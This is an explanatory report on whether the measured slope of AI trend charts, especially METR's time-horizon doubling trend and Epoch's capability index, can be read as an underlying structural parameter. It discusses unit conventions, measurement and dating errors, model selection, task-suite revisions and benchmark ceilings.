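# Does the measured slope of an AI trend equal the underlying parameter it is used to estimate?

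## What is a measured slope, and what is it supposed to estimate?

Researchers who track AI plot many quantities against time, such as the length of task that AI models can complete, composite test scores, the computing power needed for a given performance, numbers of users, and revenue. Many of these series grow by a roughly constant percentage each year, so analysts take the logarithm and fit a straight line. The measured slope is the growth rate from that fit. For a composite test score, which needs no logarithm, it is the number of points gained per year.

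Forecasters often treat the measured slope as an underlying quantity, such as the rate at which AI capability grows, the return on research effort, or the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Doing so requires assumptions that cannot be derived from the fitted line.

### The METR trend

The best-known slope of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested 12 frontier models (the best available when they came out, between 2019 and 2025) on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a skilled person from about a second to about 30 hours, and the team timed professionals on most of them. For each model, the team estimated a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model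 completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. The team regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the result, also extended the trend line, projecting that in under five years AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. In the paper, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, though their closing discussion gives mid-2030 as the later end. The Indian Express described the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and compared it to Moore's Law,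 the observation about chip density that held up for more than 50 years.

### Log points and doubling times

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 1 hour to 2. A quantity H that grows at a constant rate therefore traces a straight line,

ln H(t) = a + s·t

where t is the date in years, a sets the height of the line and s is its slope in log points per year. Two conversions follow:

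doubling time in years = ln 2 / s = 0.693 / s

yearly multiple = e^s

Seven months is 0.583 of a year, so a seven-month doubling time means s = 0.693 / 0.583 = 1.19 log points a year, and the horizon grows by a factor of e^1.19, or about 3.3, each year. METR's exact figure of 207 days gives 1.22 log points. The ends of its confidence interval correspond to yearly multiples of about 2.9 and 4.6, which compound to 24-fold and 97-fold increases over three years.

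The same arithmetic can be used to estimate past horizons. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, did this for the podcaster Daniel Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He started from a horizon of two hours in September 2025 and halved it every seven months. Going back thirty months, to GPT-4's release in March 2023, takes 4.3 halvings and gives a horizon of about 6 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, so the line is roughly right there.

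Growth rates in log points are easier to combine than doubling times because they add when factors multiply. Suppose a horizon were the product of two factors that each double once a year. Each factor grows at 0.69 log points a year, so the product grows at 1.39 and doubles every six months. Adding or averaging the two doubling times would give the wrong answer.

### Time horizons and capability indices

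METR gets a model's horizon from its success curve, the fitted curve of success probability against task length:

probability of success = σ( b · (log₂ h − log₂ t) )

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. The steepness b sets how fast the success rate falls with each doubling of task length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a b of about 0.6, so a model would succeed on about 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

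A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's chance of success is also not 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. A later METR note by one of the paper's main authors put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

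Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistical model used to estimate the horizons doesn't include release dates. The exponential growth appears only when someone plots the finished estimates against release date. The slope is therefore a second estimate, based on the first, and any errors in the horizons carry over into it.

A capability index condenses many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

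score = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) )

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks is spread. A fit to 179 models and 38 benchmarks yields all three sets of numbers at once. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year.

The unit behind the 0.55 is a convention, because doubling every C and D and halving every α fits the data equally well. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch's published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses a different convention, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If ECI is anchored to that version, 0.84 units equal 20 ECI points, and the same trend has a slope of about 13. The slope of a log horizon does not have this particular problem,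 since switching from minutes to hours moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

### What "structural" means

"The trend" can mean three different things. The fitted slope is a property of the points on a chart. The true growth rate is how fast the thing those points are meant to track, such as the ability to do software work, actually rose. There may also be a structural parameter behind that growth, which is a quantity in a causal model that stays the same when inputs or policies change.

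The last idea, the structural parameter, comes from economics in the 1940s. *Causal programming* (2018) recounts an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, in which consumer spending y depends on income x through y = βx + α. Haavelmo meant that if someone repeatedly gave consumers a total income of x, they would on average spend y. The equation then predicts the outcome of an experiment, and β is structural. This is a stronger claim than an analyst makes by fitting the equation to past data and hoping it will keep holding if the economy doesn't change much.

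*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) reports that Jacob Marschak, who supported Haavelmo's work, drew a related distinction between "meteorological" and "engineering" inference. A weather forecaster predicts a system he cannot alter, while an engineer has to know what happens when he alters it. The engineer needs relations that have a property called autonomy, which *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) credits to Haavelmo. An autonomous relation continues to hold whatever controls someone applies to the other variables in the system. *Causal Inference* (2025) cautions that autonomy is not guaranteed, and economists know one form of this failure as the Lucas critique.

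For AI, a relation between training compute (the computing power used to make a model) and the time horizon would be structural if it correctly predicted how the horizon changes when developers double or halve their compute, whatever their reason. A trend line plots the horizon against calendar time, which nobody can change in this way.

### An identity for the slope

Suppose the structural parameter of interest is θ, the number of log points by which the horizon rises for each log point of some input. The logarithm of the measured horizon of model i is then a sum:

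y_i = θ·x_i + z_i + m_i + u_i

Here x_i is the logarithm of the input at the model's release date and z_i collects all other causes of progress. The measurement error is m_i, and u_i is the amount by which this particular model lies above or below the typical frontier model of its date. A least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights that depend only on the dates, so the slope of a sum equals the sum of the slopes:

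measured slope = θ × growth of the input + growth from other causes + drift in the measurement + effect of which models are included

The true growth rate is the sum of the first two terms. The equation is true by definition because z_i includes everything that the input does not explain. However, the assumption that the other terms are zero, which is usually unstated, can be false.

The numbers in the following table are made up for illustration. In both cases the input grows by 2.0 log points a year and the chart shows a slope of 1.2, close to METR's.

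| Log points per year | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| θ × growth of the input | 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5 | 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 |
| Growth from other causes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Drift in the measurement | 0.2 | 0 |
| Effect of which models are included | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Measured slope** | **1.2** | **1.2** |
| Measured slope if input growth halves | 0.95 | 0.6 |

The measured horizon doubles about every seven months in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from the chart. In case A, however, true ability grows by only 0.9 log points a year, doubling every nine months, and the input accounts for just 0.5 of those log points. An analyst who credits the whole measured slope to the input computes θ = 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, more than twice the real value of 0.25. The mistake stays hidden until the input's growth rate changes. If a chip shortage halves that rate, the analyst expects the measured doubling time to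 rise to 14 months, but it rises only to about 9.

### Six conditions for equality

Six conditions must hold for us to recover θ from the slope. Together, they ensure that each unwanted term is zero or has a known value, and that we can separate the remaining product into its factors.

1. The scale has constant units. A log point of horizon must represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale, which Nguyen and Fithian dispute for the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.
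2. Measurement errors are unrelated to date. An error that doubles every horizon adds 0.69 to every point and leaves the slope alone. If the same error crept in gradually over six years, it would add about 0.12 log points a year.
3. A constant rule decides which models enter the data. If evaluators test every notable model in the early years and only the strongest ones later, the line tilts upward with no change in progress.
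4. The window contains one regime, a period in which the process behind the trend keeps the same form and parameters. Otherwise the fit blends two slopes, and METR's own later estimates differ by period: METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole series and 130.8 days since 2023.
5. Other causes of growth are absent, or the analyst knows their size and can subtract it.
6. The growth of the input is known and steady. It must be known because θ comes out only by dividing by it. It should be steady because inputs may act with a delay, so that after a recent change the slope still reflects the old rate.

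The last two are in tension. When an input and the other causes all grow steadily, they all look like straight lines, and the series alone can't be used to separate their effects. That requires other evidence, such as an experiment or a period in which one cause changed and the others did not.

Measurement error seems to be a fairly small problem for METR's long-run slope. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in the horizons are highly correlated across models, because an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks moves all the estimates together, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon. The METR note adds that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time little. Recent years are a greater concern in the note, because most of the longest tasks have no human timings, and a systematic mistake in their estimated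 lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### Extending a line and explaining it

A forecaster who only wants to know where the charted series will be next year needs much less than all six conditions. The total must stay at 1.2, but its breakdown doesn't matter. The regime must last through the forecast period and the input must keep growing at its old pace, though the forecaster need not know that pace. Other causes can contribute to the trend as long as they continue too. The units of the scale must not change over the range being forecast, and the rule for including models must stay the same. A forecast of the chart should even include steady drift in the measurement. In a forecast of real ability, however, drift and selection are errors again. In case A they add 0.3 log points a year, which overstates ability by a factor of 4.5 after five years.

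A slope can therefore forecast well without being structural. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to 2023–2025 models alone, leaving out the shortest tasks, and it agreed with the trend since 2019. That agreement is decent evidence for extending the line, but it gives no evidence about whether compute, better algorithms or something else produced the trend. Ho and colleagues likewise warn that their own projection of the capability index to October 2028 takes no account of what drives the trend.

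Forecasts that extend a trend without knowing its drivers can go wrong when one of those drivers changes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a forecaster now at METR, recalls that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making forecasts for the year, the forecaster found those for software engineering "much too conservative". Kwa and colleagues had already named possible causes of such a break in the trend, including training models specifically to act as agents and, later, the automation of AI research. They attributed most of their uncertainty about when the horizon will reach one month to future changes in the trend and to the gap between test tasks and real work, neither of which their statistical interval covers.

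A forecast can depend heavily on factors that the past slope doesn't determine. The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, includes a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the horizon becomes. According to the METR note, there is little data on that parameter, and changing it can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

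## Does each doubling of the time horizon represent the same gain in ability?

The AI Futures parameter concerns future doublings, but the same question applies to those already on METR's chart. Whether the doubling from 4 minutes to 8 was as large a gain in ability as the one from 1 hour to 2 depends on how much a task's difficulty for AI models increases with its length.

### Ability growth divided by steepness

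The success curve is easier to work with in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: 0 at a 50% chance, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. In these units METR's curve becomes a straight line:

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(task length)

With length in minutes, a is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, which serves here as its ability. Each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by the steepness b. At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so

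log₂(horizon) = a / b

If all models have the same b and ability at the frontier grows by g log-odds a year, the horizon doubles g / b times a year.

In a hypothetical case where ability rises by 1.5 log-odds a year, the horizon doubles three times a year if b = 0.5 and six times if b = 0.25. The AI models improve equally fast in both cases, but when b = 0.25, extra length adds less difficulty, so the same improvement produces more doublings.

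METR's 207-day doubling time amounts to 1.76 doublings a year. The typical steepness is about 0.6 log-odds per doubling, so ability has risen by roughly 1.06 log-odds a year. At that rate, if a model succeeds on half of the tasks of some length, its successor a year later would succeed on 74% of them, and its successor two years later on 89%.

When b is close to zero, task length barely predicts success, so the horizon means little. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR had this problem with video-understanding tasks, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated.

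A further complication is that METR estimates a separate b for each model. In another made-up example, two models both have a = 3, so each succeeds on 95% of one-minute tasks. The first has b = 0.5 and a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The second has b = 0.4 and a horizon of 2^7.5, or 181 minutes. The second model is better at long tasks but no better at one-minute tasks, so no single number describes the difference in ability. Across a series of such models, the slope of the horizon depends on both the growth in a and any change in b.

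### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Even with one b for all models, METR's formula assumes that going from 2 minutes to 4 makes a task harder by the same amount as going from 2 hours to 4. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer:

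log-odds of success = a − b · f(log₂ task length)

All the AI models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR had tried splines earlier, but they didn't improve its predictions. The pair think this was probably because METR gave each AI model its own spline.

Their second version borrows from item-response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each task has its own difficulty, which varies around f, and tasks from the same family (variations on one exercise) tend to be similarly difficult. This version also gives less weight to repeated runs of one AI model on one task, because they carry overlapping information. In 83% of cases the runs either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent runs would have agreed only about 60% of the time.

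To compare the versions, they split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth. They used four scoring rules, two for the predicted probabilities and two for the 50% and 80% horizons, and combined each with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 scores. The baseline was a straight-line fit with one b for all AI models, which had beaten METR's original method on 11 of the 12 scores. Both new versions beat the baseline on all 12.

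Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The three fits are nearly identical for the strongest models. Most models have too little data to show a clear improvement individually, so the evidence comes from the pooled result.

The fitted f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in that stretch are about equally difficult for AI, although the longest take people fifteen times as long as the shortest. A tenfold gain in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. With the spline, the growth of the horizon becomes

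doublings per year = g / (b · f′)

where f′ is the local slope of f, the difficulty added by one more doubling of length.

In a made-up example, ability rises by 1.5 log-odds a year, b = 0.5, and f′ is 0.2 inside the flat stretch and 1 outside it. The horizon then takes less than 3 months to grow tenfold (3.3 doublings) from 3 to 30 minutes, inside the flat stretch, and 13 months to grow tenfold again, to 5 hours. Ability grows at the same pace throughout, but an analyst who looked only at the horizons would conclude that progress had slowed to a fifth of its former speed.

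Horizons inside the flat stretch are also hard to estimate precisely. If a model is about as likely to succeed at 4-minute tasks as at 15-minute tasks, a small error in its measured success rate can move its estimated horizon from 4 minutes to 15. Under the new fits, some models' horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

### Horizons that behave like ability scores

Despite these corrections, Nguyen and Fithian found a result that partly supports the METR chart. Their second version gives each AI model an ability score, a. When they stretched and shifted these scores to fit the logarithms of METR's published horizons, the two series nearly coincided, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's horizons are visibly closer to the rescaled abilities than to the new horizon estimates, which were meant to be better.

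The two methods convert ability into minutes differently. METR's straight line gives log₂(horizon) = a / b directly, while the spline version must also invert f. The estimate of a / b uses a model's results across all the tasks, from seconds to many hours, and the flat stretch covers only a small part of that range. Assuming a straight line therefore distorts the ability estimates only a little. It distorts the conversion into minutes more, but only for models whose horizons fall in the flat stretch.

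METR's slope may thus be a better estimate of how fast ability grew than of how fast the true horizon grew. The pair argue that if f is bent, the plotted quantity should not be called a time horizon, though it may still be a valuable measure of ability. They do not dispute the exponential trend. The match would not have been close if f had been more sharply bent.

That is a reason to be cautious about the next few doublings. METR's tasks extend to about 30 hours, and f may not stay straight beyond that. If tasks of 30 to 300 hours were about equally hard for AI, the horizon could rise quickly through that range with little gain in ability. If f became steeper there, the horizon would stall while ability kept growing. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing from one task to the next.

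### Why the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate

METR's 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, and its 50% horizon every 207 days. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, called this similarity a puzzle, because an 80% success rate requires much more robust performance and might be expected to improve more slowly.

METR's formula shows what the match requires. At the 80% horizon the log-odds are 1.39, so

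log₂(80% horizon) = (a − 1.39) / b = log₂(50% horizon) − 1.39 / b

When b is the same for every model, the two lines are a fixed distance apart, so they have the same slope. At b = 0.6, the gap is 2.3 doublings. The matching doubling times are evidence that b has not changed much, but they are not an independent measurement of progress.

The 50% and 80% horizons would grow at different rates if b changed over time. Suppose that new models failed mainly because they lacked some particular skill, whatever the length of the task. Length would then matter less, and b would fall. If b fell from 0.6 to 0.3 over five years, the gap between the two horizons would widen from 2.3 doublings to 4.6. If the 50% horizon still doubled every 207 days, the 80% horizon would double about every 280 days.

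Ududec, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to explain the pattern from the way tasks unfold. He divides a task into n steps, all of them necessary, so that the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each step. Equivalently,

chance of success = exp(−total surprisal)

where a step's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its chance of success. Ten steps with a 95% chance each have a total surprisal of 0.51, and the task succeeds 60% of the time. If the total grows as c·n^k, where c is lower for better models and k is the same for all, then every horizon is proportional to c^(−1/k). Lowering c multiplies the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor. Ududec did not claim to have solved the slope puzzle. He reported that his fit removed a pattern of correlated errors between AI models that METR's curve leaves behind, but not a similar pattern between tasks.

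*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) describes the simplest case, k = 1, where the hazard is constant. In this model, an AI agent runs the same risk of failing during each minute of human working time, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. The 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and if the hazard halves every seven months, all horizons double every seven months.

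A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured one four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) challenged the constant hazard by fitting a Weibull curve, which has the same form as Ududec's with k free to vary. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports fitted values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. Those values imply that the 80% horizon is 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which covers the measured range. Ord then abandoned the constant hazard and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

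Zhao argues that the curves cannot support this conclusion either. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Nearly all the successes on longer tasks then come from the less risky ones, so the pooled success rate falls more slowly than it would under any single constant hazard, as if the hazard declined. Such a mixture could produce any METR-type curve with b up to about 0.69. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao's preprint reports no sign of declining hazards in them. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, these runs suggest rising hazards, if anything, under assumptions that the data cannot verify.

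*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a different account, without a hazard. It treats a task's length as the exponential of an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. In its simplest form, a model with horizon h has odds of h to t of completing a task of length t, so a model with a two-hour horizon has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task. This is METR's curve with b = 0.69, and it makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. All these accounts produce equal slopes as long as the shape of the curve stays fixed, so equal slopes cannot show which account is right.

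### When the human times are wrong

The horizontal axis of the success curve comes from human timings. If the error in those timings varies with task length, it stretches or compresses the scale.

METR found an example when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from open-source projects. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the estimated task times caused the difference. Annotators had sorted the problems into broad time ranges, imagining an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR timed its own contractors, who were new to the code, on six of the problems. The four that annotators had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two they had put at 1 to 4 hours took between 2 and 3 hours.

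For problems in the shortest range, METR used 3.9 minutes, but the contractors averaged 33. For the range of 1 to 4 hours, METR used 120 minutes and the contractors averaged 132. The longer problems therefore take four times as long as the short ones in contractor time, or two doublings, but 31 times as long in the annotators' time, or almost five. Each doubling of contractor time corresponds to about 2.5 doublings on the benchmark's scale. Correcting the 70 days by that factor gives about 173 days, which is more than METR's 143, so the timing error is large enough to explain the whole difference. The correction is rough because it relies on only six timed problems.

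The distortion is also visible in the individual horizons that Kwa and colleagues report:

| AI model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

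The weakest models' horizons shrink by more than half on SWE-bench Verified, while the strongest model's horizon doesn't shrink at all, so the line through the second column of horizons is steeper.

METR's own tasks may have the opposite error. A task's recorded length is the average time taken by the people who completed it, and on the longer tasks that was often fewer than half of those who tried. Kwa and colleagues think leaving out the failures makes the recorded times too short, especially for long tasks. This would compress the top of the scale and make the measured slope too low.

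### Does ability have a unit?

This report has so far measured ability in log-odds, but that choice is open to dispute. Test scores rank models, although equal gains in score, unlike equal rises in temperature, don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. Going from 40% to 60% may take more or less improvement than going from 60% to 80%. The logistic curve assumes a particular conversion from scores to ability. In its basic form, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two.

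For capability indices such as ECI, a little algebra shows how much rests on that assumption. Take ECI's formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), and define a new capability K = e^C and a new difficulty L = e^D. The formula becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + L^α)

and it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. On the first scale, the frontier rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the figure that Ho and colleagues found. On the second it grows by 73% a year, so each year's gain is larger than the last. No benchmark result could favour one scale over the other. Unlike the choice between ECI's original and published units, this one decides whether progress looks steady or explosive.

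The size of a gain in time horizon also depends on whether it is counted in minutes or doublings. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes and its o3 had one of 110 minutes. That 71-minute gain is larger than all the progress from zero to o1, but it is only 1.5 of the nearly 12 doublings since GPT-2. Few people would say that AI ability more than doubled between two neighbouring releases, which is a reason to prefer counting in doublings, but that reason rests on intuition rather than measurement.

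The best reply is that human time is a scale defined independently of the test scores. An eight-hour task takes a person twice as long as a four-hour one and costs about twice as much in wages, whatever statistical model anyone fits to the scores. Nguyen and Fithian call this approach capability anchoring and regard it as the key idea of the METR chart. ECI has no such anchor, so it can combine many benchmarks that nobody has timed, but its units are harder to interpret.

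The reply works for the horizon but not for ability. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will complete week-long tasks can work in hours. But estimating a structural parameter, such as the ability gained per doubling of computing power, requires choosing a unit of ability, and the estimate depends on that choice. If the unit is log-odds, two gains are equal when they raise the log-odds of success on any given task by the same amount, which can be tested. By that standard, METR's doublings look roughly equal, except between 2 and 30 minutes.

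The time a task takes a human also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few problems from METR's own code that its regular maintainers had already solved. Three problems that each took a maintainer 5 minutes took contractors 69 to 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. From the short problems to the long one, the time rises by two doublings for maintainers but only about half a doubling for contractors. Four problems are too few to establish a ratio, but if the pattern held more widely, the same AI progress would produce a much steeper trend in maintainer minutes than in contractor minutes.

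## How do scoring rules, measurement errors and the choice of models change the slope?

Even if every doubling of the time horizon represented the same gain in ability, the points on METR's chart would still be estimates for a selected set of models, plotted against dates that may not be the relevant ones. These imperfections change the slope mainly if they are correlated with time.

### Errors in the scores

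Suppose that the true logarithm of the horizon is a + s·t and that the measured one also contains an error e. On average, a least-squares fit then gives

measured slope = s + cov(t, e) / var(t)

where var(t) is the variance of the dates and cov(t, e) is the covariance of date and error, which is positive if later models tend to have larger errors. When the errors have nothing to do with the date, the covariance is zero on average and the slope is right on average. The errors then only make it less certain:

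standard error of the slope = sd(e) / ( sd(t) · √n )

Here sd is the standard deviation and n is the number of models.

METR says in a note on the limits of its method that its error bars are usually about a factor of two in each direction. If that is a 95% interval, sd(e) is about 0.35 log points. With 12 models spaced evenly over six years, the standard error of the slope is 0.054 log points a year, so a measured doubling time of 207 days would have an interval of about 190 to 227 days. With four models spaced over one year, the standard error is nearly nine times as large, and the same measured slope would be compatible with doubling times from 118 days to more than two years. This calculation treats the errors as independent, but METR's are partly shared, so both intervals should be narrower.

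If the error instead grows by d log points a year, the covariance term equals d and the fitted slope is s + d. Adding more models doesn't remove this bias, because they have the same growing error.

### Errors in the dates

A model's release date is usually known exactly, but an analyst who wants to relate ability to computing power or research effort needs to know when the model was trained, and companies can hold a finished model back for months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the AI company Anthropic finished training three models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. All three were still unreleased when METR reported on them on 5 November.

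If every model came out exactly four months after training, the whole line would move four months to the right and its slope would stay the same. If the delay varies at random, the slope shrinks:

measured slope = s · var(x) / ( var(x) + var(error) )

where x is the true date. The dates are now more spread out than they should be, while the scores are not, so the line becomes flatter.

In a made-up example, a delay has a standard deviation of three months, or 0.25 years, so its variance is 0.0625. If the dates are spread evenly over six years, their variance is 3 and the slope shrinks by only 2%. If they are spread evenly over one year, their variance is 0.083 and the slope shrinks by 43%, so a true doubling time of 200 days would appear as 350 days.

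A steadily shrinking delay between training and release can also make the slope too steep. Suppose developers train a series of models over four years while the delay falls from eight months to two. The release dates then span only three and a half years, so the slope against release date is 14% higher than the slope against training date.

It can also be unclear which version of a model a date belongs to. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) pointed out that two internal models in METR's chart of Anthropic's progress have the same dates as public ones, and took each pair to be two versions of one underlying model. The two scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent slope.

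### A correction and a change of tasks

In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake that had affected strong and weak models differently. The old fitting procedure penalized steep success curves, which made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

A flatter curve raises the task length at which a strong model succeeds 50% of the time and lowers it for a weak model. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. With a steepness b of 0.6, its curve falls to 50% at 9.9 hours. If the penalty reduces b to 0.5, the curve reaches 50% at 13.7 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of two-minute tasks, the same reduction in b moves the 50% point from 24 seconds to 18. Since the strong models are the recent ones, both changes make the trend steeper.

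The effect on METR's slope was probably small. A horizon that needed a 20% cut was 0.22 log points too high. If that error had built up evenly over three years, it would have added 0.07 log points a year to the slope, and the doubling time since 2023 would have been about 136 days rather than the 131 METR estimated.

Changing the tasks had made a bigger difference two months earlier. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89.

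Revised horizons for two models account for most of the change in the slope since 2023. METR lowered its estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. Together the revisions widen the gap between these models, which were released 2.4 years apart, by 0.87 log points, or 0.36 a year. The slope for all models since 2023 rose by 0.40, from 1.53 to 1.94 log points a year. METR also used fewer models for the new trend, so the tasks may not explain all of the rise.

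METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite an improvement. Both slopes may be right, because each describes progress on a particular collection of tasks. But the choice of collection changed the growth rate by a quarter, so anyone who uses the slope as the growth rate of AI ability has to say which collection represents that ability. The new doubling time lies within the old 95% interval, but this is only limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR had kept most of the old ones.

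### The ceiling

Progress becomes difficult to measure on an ordinary benchmark when models start to answer its hardest questions, because their scores bunch together below the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, so the slope fell from about 14 points a year to about 2. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which makes a score much above 93% impossible without cheating, so few people would conclude from the lower slope that progress had become seven times slower.

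METR's horizon estimates become imprecise when a model completes nearly every task in the suite. Locating a horizon requires long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it completes. With few failures, the data still put a lower limit on the horizon but hardly any upper limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more at the time, and people had been timed on only 5 of them. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

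When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its recorded performance. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. The same change did not substantially lower any other model's horizon, because the others failed enough long tasks to constrain the curve.

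The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. A handful of machine-learning research problems from METR's RE-Bench cause almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are genuine and regards the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

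Random errors in task length flatten the success curve, just as random errors in dates flatten a trend line. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are also likely to be there partly because someone overestimated their length.

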